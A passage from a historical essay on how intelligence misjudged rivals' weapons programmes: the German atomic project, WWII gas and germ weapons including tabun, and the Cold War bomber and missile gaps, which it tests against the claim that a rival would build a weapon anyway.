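Popp and colleagues "disagree sharply" with the second half of this. After its conquests, Germany had access to cyclotrons in Copenhagen and Paris that could have supported research on plutonium. Heisenberg helped block a plan to move the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, and the German physicist in charge of the Paris one kept members of the uranium project away from it. No German group produced an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which Frisch and Peierls had written in a few days. Kant adds that Heisenberg lost interest in the details once he thought he had solved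 the basic theory, and that he was publishing on elementary particles in 1943 and 1944.

Walker's case rests partly on his claim that by the summer of 1942 neither Heisenberg nor anyone in Britain or America had a comprehensive grasp of bomb physics. Reed, who also co-wrote the 2026 study, objects that British and American reports of 1940 and 1941 had already dealt with the amount of uranium required, the size of the explosion and the danger of a bomb going off too early. Reed seems right about this, since those reports exist and no German counterpart has turned up.

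The scientists' own explanations are less reliable. At Farm Hall, after the news of Hiroshima, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, said that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, "on principle". Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, another of the younger men, said privately that this might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist who led the Allied investigation, thought that the Germans had been after a bomb all along and had failed to understand how it differed from a reactor. Kant thinks that some of the scientists wanted a bomb more than others.

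This dispute matters less to the racing argument than how fiercely it is argued would suggest, because even a hundred scientists working as hard as they could on the budget they had would not have produced a bomb by 1945.

### How the fear faded

The first reassuring evidence came from German scientific journals, which Peierls read for the British during the first years of the war. He found no sign of a crash programme that had absorbed the country's physicists. There did seem to be some atomic research, probably involving Heisenberg, but "on the whole, my findings were reassuring." In August 1942, two months after Compton had predicted German bombs for the following year, Peierls and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, reviewed about six months of German papers and found mostly matters of minor importance.

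Popp and colleagues count about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Soviet scientists drew the same conclusion as Peierls from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg published. The Americans probably never studied the German literature systematically.

*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how American scientists improvised an intelligence effort in 1942 that relied on their contacts in Europe and produced little of use. In the summer of 1943, the government gave control of all atomic intelligence to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who was then in charge of both building the bomb and finding out whether the enemy had one. The decision to move from research to production had been made about a year earlier.

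The British had better sources, including Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who spied for them while working for a scientific publisher in Germany. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) describes how R. V. Jones, a British scientific intelligence officer, noticed that the Germans were releasing atomic research they had kept secret for nearly two years. He inferred that they had considered a bomb, judged it impracticable and let their scientists publish to claim the credit. Rosbaud's reports agreed with this. According to Wellerstein, the British had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German project was going nowhere, because they could follow Heisenberg's movements too easily and saw no attempt to build industrial plants.

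They passed this on to Groves, who wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, on 17 January 1944. Groves agreed that German use of an atomic weapon was unlikely, but he would not treat the British view as final. There were repeated reports that the enemy had enough raw material, and German scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. He wrote that both "must be explained away" before the Allies could safely ignore the danger.

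Finding no sign of a bomb project is evidence that none exists, even though a spy could have missed it, and it is strong evidence if the project would be hard to hide. By 1944 Groves knew better than anyone how large a bomb project had to be. His two remaining worries were that Germany had uranium and that its scientists had been interested early on. Both reports were true, but they were a poor test because they were also compatible with a small research project.

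The same reassuring facts could also look like a trick. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote to Groves's security staff about a paper in a German journal. Taken at face value, the paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer cautioned that it might reflect "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance" on the decisive point. Fuchs had raised a similar doubt about another paper in 1941. Such a suspicion is hard to refute, because a good deception would produce the same evidence as real German weakness.

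Senior officials changed their language before anyone had proof. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy." In June he told some of the same people that the project "had been in a serious race with Germany" and that the Germans had probably been ahead at first. Wellerstein points to the change of tense. By June, Stimson was using the German threat to justify what the project had already done.

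The proof came from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe to seize laboratories, papers and people. The team examined captured documents and facilities, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Goudsmit concluded from this evidence in late November 1944 that Germany had no atomic bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time". Groves was apparently not fully convinced until the Allies had rounded up the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

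### Why the project went on

Groves's letter to Dill reads as if he would have stopped had someone settled his doubts about Germany. But two months later, over dinner at the Los Alamos house where he was living, Rotblat heard Groves remark that the real purpose of the bomb was, of course, to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat published this account four decades later and did not vouch for the exact words, but he remembered being shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day to hold down the German army.

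He did not leave at once because, as he explained in an account quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. The German threat was a condition of his work, and for a while he reasoned much as Groves did. Unlike Groves, he stopped working on the bomb when the evidence changed. When he asked to leave, the security officers at Los Alamos produced a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily showed that it was nonsense, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

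Because of the ban, the other scientists did not hear the argument for stopping from the one colleague who had acted on it. Probably few would have followed him. Those who told Rotblat they were curious to see whether the bomb would work often added that the time to debate its use was after the test, and some wanted to wait until the war was over. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* also attributes their continued work largely to inertia, along with a hope of ending the war in the Far East. Some objected later, when using the bomb on Japan came under discussion, but they objected to its use rather than its construction, and by then it was nearly finished.

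American officials were discussing Japan as a possible target well before the German threat disappeared. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, told Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they were thinking of using the bomb on Japan rather than Germany. American intelligence did not think Japan could build one. The claim that a rival would build the bomb anyway therefore could not justify continuing the programme against Japan, and the argument had to be that the bomb would help win the war.

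### Was the sprint a mistake?

The Manhattan Project fits Belfield and Ruhl's description of a mistaken sprint, and the mistake may have had very large consequences. Walker's account implies that no country would have had an atomic bomb in 1945 without the fear of a German one. He finds it difficult to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without the German project and credible reports of it, and equally hard to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the American bomb.

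The reply is that nobody could have known this in 1941 or 1942. The Germans had discovered fission, restricted their uranium and put the army in charge. In May 1940 American newspapers reported that every German scientist in the field had been ordered to drop all other work, which was false but hard to check. The belief that the two sides were level was also roughly correct, as the experiments in Leipzig and Chicago showed. Wellerstein considers the fears up to 1942 arguably justified. Preston describes the belief in a German bomb programme as mistaken in his thesis, but finds the response "wholly understandable".

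The 2026 study gives this reply some unexpected support. It finds "absolutely no credibility" in the idea of Hitler's atomic bomb, but it also finds that a German project begun in mid-1940 had a small chance of producing bombs in 1944. In June 1942, Compton could not tell that Germany had missed that chance. His date of 1943 was too early even for the best German case, but a more careful warning would have been reasonable. If the Allies had waited until they were certain, they would still have been at least three years from a bomb of their own.

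The decision of 1942 was fairly sound, but the later handling of evidence was not. Under Jack Davis's scale, blame depends on whether a suitable method existed and whether anyone used it. Reading the German journals took few resources, and Peierls had shown that it worked, but the Americans did not do it systematically. Doing so probably would not have changed the decision in 1942, because, as Popp and colleagues say, no prudent intelligence officer would have accepted the journals as conclusive, but it could have prepared Groves to believe the British eighteen months later.

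By 1944, stopping the project would also have saved less money with each passing month, so even a small remaining chance of a German bomb could seem to justify the remaining expense. But the dangers of creating the weapon still lay ahead, and they counted against continuing. In his letter, Groves weighed only the danger of being wrong about Germany.

### What Germany would have done

On *existence*, Germany had a research project but no sprint to build a bomb. A small group under the inventor Manfred von Ardenne, with ties to the Post Ministry, also had some ambition for a bomb at times but achieved little, according to Kant. On *timing*, the claim fails by years, because the Germans had no working reactor when the war ended.

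The evidence on *independence* is unusually good because the Germans knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project. Germany's actions are therefore a fair guide to what it would have done had the Allies held back, and it did not build a bomb. Allied restraint would not have given Germany more time either, since it surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first American test. The Allies could have gone on bombing German factories without an atomic project of their own.

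The evidence for German ignorance of the Manhattan Project comes mainly from *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013). Walther Gerlach, who directed the German project from early 1944, told a British officer that he and his colleagues had known "absolutely nothing" about uranium work in enemy countries. When they first heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg suggested that some American dilettante had bluffed. The German scientists had thought they were well ahead and expected the Allies to want their reactor research. As late as February 1945, German intelligence radioed a supposed agent in America, whom the FBI controlled, to ask where the Americans made heavy water and how laboratories protected people from radiation. The questions did not mention uranium enrichment and gave no sign that German intelligence knew about the huge graphite reactors already running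 at Hanford.

This ignorance was partly luck. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission and guessed that they were working on a bomb. If a German had made the same guess in 1940 and persuaded the army, the Allied project might have provoked the all-out German effort it was meant to beat, though no record can show how Hitler's government would have reacted.

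The German record also has gaps. The original German transcripts from Farm Hall are apparently lost, and the scientists may have suspected they were being recorded. Kurt Diebner, who ran a separate research group from Heisenberg's, said almost nothing in the recorded discussion of Hiroshima, so it is hard to tell what he knew. Heisenberg recalled that in July 1944 an official asked him about a rumour that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and nobody has traced the rumour's source. Wellerstein thinks the Alsos mission missed some things, although he does not accept later writers' more dramatic claims about secret German weapons.

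## Gas and germ weapons in the Second World War

Germany and the Allies also misjudged each other's germ and gas weapons. The British and Americans feared a German germ-weapons programme that barely existed, and built their own. The Germans had nerve agents, which were far deadlier than earlier war gases, but may have held them back partly because they wrongly thought the Allies had them too.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using gas and germ weapons in war, but not possessing them. Britain, France and Germany had joined it by 1930, though the United States had not. In September 1939 Germany told Britain that it would observe the protocol, but reserved "complete freedom of action" if an enemy broke it. A government could therefore prepare such weapons for retaliation, and its enemies had to guess whether it was.

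### The reports about Germany

The suspicion of Germany had some basis. In 1915 German agents in the United States had infected horses and cattle bound for the Allies. Later evidence was much weaker. In 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of *The Times*, published what he said were secret German papers about tests with bacteria in the Paris Metro. Nordmann (2008), in *The Tyranny of Experts*, gives good reasons to doubt the papers. Notes supposedly scribbled during a test included a count of exactly 1,124,781 bacterial colonies. The originals have disappeared, and Steed's executor thought he might have destroyed them in 1939.

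Three British bacteriologists examined Steed's claims for the government. They thought germ warfare unlikely but would not rule it out, and said that real experiments would take "very much the form and method" of those he described. The resemblance was weak evidence of authenticity, because a competent forger would also have described plausible experiments.

The British government set up a committee on germ weapons in 1936 "because of reports that Germany was exploring the field", according to a War Cabinet minute quoted on the blog Freethought Manifesto (2010). Research began in 1940 at Porton Down, the army's chemical weapons station in southern England. According to the same minute, the work was almost entirely offensive in content, but its aim was to plan defences and make retaliation possible. History News Network's *Files reveal Britain's secret biological weapons trials in second world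 war* reports that Britain made five million anthrax-filled cakes to infect German cattle. Britain never used them. Dstl, the British defence laboratory, still describes the 1943 anthrax trials on the Scottish island of Gruinard as taking place "amid threat of bio-warfare from Germany".

### How the Americans joined in

George Merck, who directed the American germ warfare programme in its early years, wrote a secret account of it for the secretary of war just after the fighting ended, titled *Activities of the United States in the Field of Biological Warfare*. In it he is candid about how little anyone knew. In 1933 an army medical officer had judged germ warfare more theoretical than practical, and most of the scientists who met to discuss it in 1940 saw no significant threat. The evidence of foreign work available in 1941 rested "largely upon rumor", but there was enough to worry officials.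 That October Henry Stimson, then secretary of war, asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the question.

Its committee reported in February 1942 that germ warfare was feasible and that the country should prepare both offensive and defensive measures. The committee admitted that the value of such weapons was debatable until somebody tried them, but thought it wise to assume that a nation at war would vigorously use "any method which appears to offer advantages". This is a general form of the inevitability premise. It doesn't depend on information about any particular rival, so evidence about Germany could not easily count against it.

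Stimson told Roosevelt in April that germ warfare was "dirty business" but that the country had to be ready. He wanted a civilian agency in charge, partly so that the public would not suspect the War Department of planning to use germs offensively. An attack on American cattle with rinderpest, a deadly livestock disease, seemed the most urgent danger. That same month, German intelligence received a false report that the Allies were preparing to attack German farms with potato beetles and disease-carrying ticks.

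Roosevelt approved the American germ weapons programme on 15 May 1942. Eight days later, a German officer told the army's veterinary inspectorate that Hitler had forbidden any preparations for offensive germ warfare.

The American agency started with $200,000, according to *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs* by Franz, Parrott and Takafuji. The army's Chemical Warfare Service soon received millions more to build laboratories. Construction began in April 1943 at Camp Detrick in Maryland, the main research centre. At its peak, the army's programme employed about 3,900 people at four sites.

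Meanwhile, the search for German germ weapons produced very little. Merck and his colleagues concluded that the intelligence agencies might not know what to look for, so they sent out instructions. When that produced nothing new, they sent their intelligence director abroad. Laboratories also tested prisoners' blood for signs that the enemy had immunised its troops, and found nothing significant. Checking whether the searchers were competent was sensible, but each failure led to a wider search, and it is unclear how many failures would have persuaded anyone that there was nothing to find.

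In December 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime American spy agency, warned that Germany might put germs in the long-range weapons it was preparing to fire at Britain. A special committee found the intelligence "meager and inconclusive", but it knew from American, British and Canadian research that such an attack was possible. The War Department therefore took on more of the germ weapons programme and sped up protective work. The Allies were treating their own experiments as evidence of what Germany might do, which is close to mirror imaging. American intelligence did not become fairly sure that the threat was unfounded until towards the end of 1944.

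### What the investigators found

The Alsos mission, which was looking for the German atomic project, also investigated germ weapons. Its experts examined more than 70 medical research sites in Europe and found no German capability to wage germ warfare. Geissler and Guillemin's *German flooding of the Pontine Marshes in World War II* reconstructs the German side mainly from wartime papers. When the Germans occupied France in 1940, they discovered that French scientists had been doing secret weapons research since the early 1920s. In response, they put the bacteriologist Heinrich Kliewe in charge of a small laboratory.

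Kliewe later argued in a report that the Allied and Soviet programmes were an imminent threat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet programme to about 1928. Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel, head of the armed forces high command, was unconvinced by Kliewe's argument. In March 1943 he told a new working group that Hitler wanted defences prepared with all possible zeal, and that "All other preparations are forbidden." The records contain no explanation, but Geissler and Guillemin suggest that Hitler had a personal horror of germs and feared retaliation.

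Some German scientists may have gone further than the order allowed. Klaus Reinhardt, a biologist at Tübingen, found letters and reports from an SS insect institute at Dachau, whose director was studying in 1944 whether mosquitoes could spread malaria artificially. Reinhardt concluded, as quoted in Popular Science, that the papers confirm "an offensive biological warfare research programme in Nazi Germany". The Trench's *Debunking the myth of Nazi mosquito-borne biological weapons* disputes this. It relies on Erhard Geissler's chapter in SIPRI's *Biological and Toxin Weapons* (1999), the standard history of these programmes up to 1945, which he edited with John Ellis van Courtland Moon. Even if Reinhardt is right about the director's intentions, preliminary experiments in the summer of 1944 do not show that British fears in 1940 were justified.

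Japan's germ weapons programme began in 1937 and centred on Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, where scientists experimented on prisoners. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, says that at least 10,000 prisoners died. Scientific American's *The Nazis’ Biowarfare Program at Dachau* contrasts Germany with Japan, whose forces also attacked Chinese cities with plague and cholera.

| | Work began | Known scale | Offensive weapons |
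|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1937 | Unit 731; at least 10,000 prisoners killed | used in China |
| Britain | 1940 | research unit at Porton Down; five million anthrax cakes | held for retaliation |
| United States | 1942 | about 3,900 staff at the peak | in development for retaliation |
| Germany | 1940 | Kliewe's small laboratory, later also a civilian network of seven research centres | none |

The Americans took precautions against Japan. They protected food and water in Hawaii and checked for germs on the balloons that Japan floated across the Pacific, but found none. Even so, Franz and colleagues find it "ironic" that much of the American effort responded to Germany when Japan was far more active. Merck's report, written after Japan's surrender, still states that no military power had used germ weapons on a larger scale than sabotage. American investigators were only then starting to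 question the Japanese scientists, who received an amnesty in return for fully disclosing their research.

For Germany, the answer on *existence* is no, apart from defensive research and perhaps the work at Dachau, so the question of *timing* hardly arises. The answer on *independence* is unusual. German leaders heard repeatedly that their enemies were preparing germ weapons, and some of those reports were true, but Hitler refused to do the same. He held back regardless of what he thought the Allies were doing, which is the reverse of the inevitability premise.

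Japan passes all three tests, since it had a large germ weapons programme, used the weapons during the war, and started before Britain or the United States. An Allied official who said in 1942 that "the enemy" was working on germ weapons would have been right about Japan, even if the official was thinking of Germany. But the Allies could have responded with vaccines and protective equipment alone, so Japan's programme does not show that an Allied weapons programme was the right response.

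The first steps are still easy to defend. Britain in 1940 expected an invasion by a country that had used germs for sabotage in the previous war, and 200,000 dollars was a small amount for the Americans to spend on a precaution. Factories and field trials are harder to justify on rumours, especially after repeated searches had failed to find a German programme. The American programme also continued after both enemies had been defeated. In October 1950 the secretary of defence approved keeping it, largely because of the Soviet Union.

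### A gas the Allies missed

Nerve agents disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles and can kill within minutes. A German chemist looking for pesticides made the first one, tabun, in 1936. It was too poisonous for farm use, but the German military developed it as a weapon. Sarin, which is even more toxic, followed, and the Allies had nothing comparable to either.

In June 1942 a War Department bulletin mentioned unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a "Nerve Gas" in Russia. The Chemical Warfare Service commented in Tactical and Technical Trends' *Nerve Gas* (1942) that American chemists knew of no such agent that was practicable to make. Germany had not used nerve gas in Russia, but it did have one. The American experts had judged what German chemists could do by what they themselves knew. This kind of mirror imaging can lead experts to miss a real weapon, as it did here, as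 well as to imagine one that doesn't exist.

Germany therefore had a monopoly, but its leaders apparently did not know it. According to the publisher's summary of Jonathan Tucker's history *War of Nerves*, reprinted by Campaign for the American Reader (2007), German intelligence wrongly concluded that the Allies had developed a similar capability.

### The meeting of May 1943

The best-known evidence for this belief is testimony that Otto Ambros, a senior chemist at I.G. Farben, gave at his trial after the war. He described a meeting with Hitler on 15 May 1943. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal transcript, Hitler kept asking what the other side had. Ambros told him that countries with more raw materials could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said he had "justified reasons to assume that Tabun, too, is known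 abroad", because it had appeared in print as early as 1902 and sarin was in the patents.

He also argued, though people often leave this out, that if Germany used these gases, other countries could very soon copy them and make far more. This warning would have been a reason for restraint even if Hitler had known for certain that the Allies had no nerve agents.

Frank Dinan, an American chemistry professor, thinks Ambros lied to Hitler on purpose. HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?* reports that Dinan found no mention of tabun in the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912, and that the German patent was secret. As a director of I.G. Farben, Ambros must have known it was secret. Dinan believes that Ambros and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, went to the meeting to talk Hitler out of using gas.

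This is possible, but it depends on Ambros having told Hitler what he later told the court. He was a defendant, later convicted over slave labour, and had an obvious interest in claiming he had prevented a gas war. If he embellished the story later, he may have meant the false statement about 1902 for the judges rather than for Hitler. Ambros also testified that Hitler did not want to use gas, although people around him did. If that is true, the conversation may have mattered less than its fame suggests.

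### The documents of February 1945

The wartime papers that Geissler and Guillemin cite are firmer evidence, though they come from very late in the war. After the Allies bombed Dresden, Hitler asked his commanders on 19 February 1945 whether Germany should renounce the Geneva Protocol and other treaties. The naval command replied the next day that this might give the enemy a pretext to start chemical warfare, and that Germany would then lose its naval bases because of enemy air superiority. General Alfred Jodl, the chief of operations, told Hitler on 23 February that renouncing the protocol would give the enemy "a free hand" to use gas and germs. He wrote that the Allies would have the advantage because they were stronger in artillery and in the air, and Hitler kept to the protocol.

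Speer's testimony at Nuremberg broadly agrees with this. He said the plan failed because military leaders resisted it, but he had heard that from an official under Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister (Nuremberg Trials Project).

Geissler and Guillemin add that the Germans presumed at this point that the Allies had nerve gas. The passages they quote from the navy and Jodl do not mention Allied nerve gas, and the argument in them does not depend on it, since the Allies had plenty of older gases and far more aircraft to deliver them. The Wilson Quarterly's *Weapons of Fear*, a review of Tucker's book, puts the Chemical Warfare Service's budget at 2 million dollars in 1940 and over a billion in 1942. Roosevelt had publicly threatened massive retaliation. The threat was serious, since Schmidt, in *Preparing for Poison Warfare*, finds that the Allies came closer to launching large-scale chemical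 attacks than historians have acknowledged.

So the false belief was probably one restraint among several, and nobody can say how much it mattered. It would have mattered most in 1943 and 1944, when Germany still had some chance of changing the course of the war. Germany's unused stock included 7,000 tons of tabun shells and bombs, according to HistoryNet, and nerve-agent attacks might have altered the outcome, according to a US Army textbook. Zilinskas called Hitler's restraint "a real mystery" in an interview for a press report, which Hot Air reposted in *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017).

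The German belief fails on *existence*, because the Allies had no nerve agents. On *timing*, Ambros may have been right that they could have caught up quickly, but the war ended without a test. On *independence*, the Allies would probably have started work only in response to Germany, as British scientists did once they had found tabun there. The Allies overlooked the danger from Germany, but an American who had claimed in 1940 that Germany would build nerve agents whatever anyone else did would have been correct on all three questions. Germany had the weapon, had it in time, and had developed it from pesticide research with no foreign programme to copy.

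Believing that the enemy had a weapon affected the Allies and Hitler in opposite ways because they faced different decisions. The Allies were deciding whether to build germ weapons, and a supposed German programme was a reason to start. Hitler already had tabun, and he had reason to hold off using it if the Allies had a stock too. With better intelligence, the Allies might have avoided much of their germ-weapons programme, but Hitler could also have learned that only Germany had tabun.

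## The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American analysts had very few ways of seeing inside the Soviet Union. Soviet police watched foreigners closely and kept them out of most of the country. Military parades were one of the few places Western officers could see new Soviet weapons, and the Soviet government chose what to show them.

At an air display in 1955, ten jet bombers of a new type, which NATO called the Bison, flew past the reviewing stand. They were probably the only Bisons in existence, but they apparently circled round and flew past again in a different formation. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history published with the original documents, observers thought they had seen at least 20 aircraft, which implied as many as 40 in all because some bombers are always under repair.

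In March 1956 a National Intelligence Estimate forecast that by mid-1959 the Soviets would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, both new heavy bombers. Its drafters admitted that they could not estimate the planned size of the force "with a confidence that satisfies us". They relied partly on a judgement that Soviet leaders would think they needed a large bomber force because missiles would not be ready to replace it. The estimate warned that the Soviets might choose to concentrate on missiles instead, which they had done by the late 1950s.

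The table compares the forecasts with the result. The 1957 and 1958 figures, which include refuelling tankers, come from a comparison in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, written by the president's son when he was a White House aide. The Soviet total comes from Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history published by the CIA.

| Heavy bombers | Source of the figure | Number |
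|---|---|---|
| Forecast in 1954 for mid-1959 | agreed estimate, jet bombers only | about 100 |
| Forecast in March 1956 for mid-1959 | agreed estimate | 700 |
| Forecast in 1957 for 1960 | estimate; Army and Joint Staff thought it too high, Navy preferred the low end | 400–600 |
| Forecast in 1958 for 1960 | revised estimate | 100–200 |
| Soviet force at its largest | later count | 150, plus about 50 tankers |
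| American B-52s built by 1962 | production total | 744 |

The 1954 forecast, made before the display, was much more accurate than the next two, because the public shock over the display had made those estimates worse.

The U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, made five flights over the Soviet Union in June and July 1956. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets already had almost 100 Bison bombers, and the U-2's photographs proved it wrong. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* says that this finished the controversy, which slightly overstates the effect, since the next year's estimate still expected at least 400 heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. Photographs of airfields couldn't show how many more bombers Soviet factories would build by then. The forecasts came down in 1958, after CIA analysts had studied the aircraft plants and concluded that the Soviets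 had given up on a rapid build-up.

By then the scare had pushed the Eisenhower administration to speed up B-52 production, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The display gave supporters of air power a better argument for bombers they had wanted long before anyone saw a Bison. Arms Control Wonk (2012) notes that a presidential commission asked in January 1948 for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable.

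### From Sputnik to the Gaither report

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October. Until then, American intelligence agencies had expected the first operational Soviet missiles in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. In December they forecast 100 missiles by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, in what Garthoff calls a "somewhat panicked reaction".

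A month earlier, President Eisenhower had received the Gaither report, in which a committee of outside experts warned that American bombers could soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. Joseph Alsop, a newspaper columnist who claimed to have invented the phrase "missile gap", recalled the alarm in a comment printed with Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"* (1974). Analysts thought the Soviets could build about 150 missiles by 1961. American bombers and missiles were concentrated at about 50 targets at most, and the United States had no system to warn of incoming missiles. Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary who took part, told people privately that reading the evidence was like looking into an abyss and seeing hell at the bottom.

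Alsop complained that Eisenhower then did very little. But *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, an overview by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, counts about a dozen strategic attack programmes that the government started or accelerated after Sputnik.

The forecasts of 1960 and 1961 are in several declassified documents:

- The State Department Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) is the estimate of February 1960.
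- The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* is the estimate of that August, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) fill in its figures for mid-1961.
- The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) is the estimate of September 1961.

The actual Soviet numbers come from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 2011), a history that two CIA analysts wrote in the 1970s and the agency later declassified.

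| Intercontinental missiles on launchers | Date of forecast | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed estimate | December 1957 | up to 500 | none given |
| Agreed estimate | February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force | February 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| CIA | August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy | August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Agreed estimate | September 1961 | 10–25 (September) | 75–125 |
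| Air Force | September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Soviet Union, actual** | | **4** | **91** |
| **United States, actual** | | **about 40 (autumn)** | **several hundred** |

### Why the forecasts were so high

Some of the error came from assuming that factories would make as much as they could. According to Parkinson and Potter, the low end of the February 1960 estimate was the output of one missile plant and the high end was the output of two. Nobody had established that even one plant was working at full speed. But Khrushchev had announced in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles", and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. Once analysts believed that mass production had begun, their main remaining question was how many plants there were.

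They also watched the test flights. In August 1959 the CIA convened a panel of missile engineers and officers, which had expected 20 to 30 new tests by July but found there had been only 15. It concluded, correctly, that the programme was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort. But the Soviets were still testing the same missile, the SS-6, and there was no sign of a successor, so the panel did not doubt that they would deploy it and thought they might have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. In fact the SS-6 was so cumbersome that the Soviet leaders had decided to field only a handful and wait for a better missile.

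The Air Force took a long pause in testing in 1958 and 1959 to mean that the missile was working well enough to deploy, while the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble. The pause was weak evidence for the Air Force's reading, since a programme in difficulty would have looked much the same from outside.

The drafters were mirror imaging when they calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases and missile sites, and used the answer as a guide to how many the Soviets would build. In February 1960 they calculated that a strong attack in mid-1961 would take 400 to 500 missiles. By August they conceded that the results varied too much with the assumptions to be a reliable basis for a forecast. A more basic problem was that they had assumed American targets, while the Soviets were putting most of their early effort into medium-range missiles aimed at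 Europe. The Wohlstetter article that counted American forecasts calls the failure to see this "ethnocentrism". In 1960 the drafters expected about 250 medium-range launchers and no growth after 1961. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviets already had 250 to 300 and would have 350 to 450 within two years.

The Air Force had the most to gain from a high estimate, because it owned the American bombers and intercontinental missiles. Its intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders would never settle for deterrence and were seeking "decisive military superiority". Self-interest plausibly explains his figures only in part, because the State Department and the Joint Staff gave figures nearly as high in some years and had no missile programs to promote. The Army and Navy, whose figures were closest to the truth, were competing with the Air Force for money and stood to gain from a low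 estimate.

The best reasoning in these documents is in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. The agencies had not identified any operational launch sites, and the estimate treated the direct evidence as insufficient. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of this evidence was negative, and that setting it aside "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". Groves resisted the same inference in 1944, when he would not take the absence of German factories as evidence that Germany had no bomb project.

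Belfield and Ruhl say in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that officials sidelined the Army and Navy. That fairly describes the public debate, but the estimates themselves included the dissent. The August 1960 estimate set the Army and Navy forecast beside the other two. That forecast, 50 missiles for mid-1961, was more than twelve times the real number, and six months before the August estimate the two services had expected about 140.

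Correcting the error in public was harder still. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. The new method was better, but the change sounded like an excuse. At a Senate hearing a week later, Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the government had changed the way it made its estimates, and the committee's lawyer cross-examined Allen Dulles, the CIA director. The Democrats had been using the issue since 1958. According to the encyclopedia entry *Missile gap*, Alsop had told his readers in 1959 that secret intelligence put the Soviet force as high as 1,500 missiles by 1963, against 130 American ones.

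### What the cameras found

U-2 flights had found no deployed missiles, but they could photograph only part of the Soviet Union. Alsop compared the task to working out the geography of Connecticut from pictures of Greenwich. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force argued that the missiles were in the places the U-2 had not photographed, and nobody could prove him wrong. After the Soviets shot down a U-2 in May 1960, flights over their territory stopped.

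Corona, the first series of American photographic satellites, returned its first usable film that August. A satellite could cover far more ground than an aircraft, but photographing the areas where missile bases were likely took several missions and some luck with the weather. An annex to the June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961) still described the trends in Soviet missile strength as "at best only dimly seen". It explained that analysts could estimate bomber numbers from good information about factories and air force units, but had to rely much more on indirect evidence for missiles.

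By that September, the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the territory where missile bases were most likely. Many suspected sites were empty, though the search also found two possible bases nobody had suspected. The agencies cut their estimate of Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

Ellsberg remembers this differently. He writes in his memoir, as the Bulletin quotes it, that the 1961 estimate found "the Soviets had exactly four ICBMs", all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, against about 40 American ones. The number four does not appear in the estimate's printed conclusions. The agencies allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers at the test site and at one base, "perhaps Plesetsk", at the low end of their range, and for other bases that the satellites had missed at the high end.

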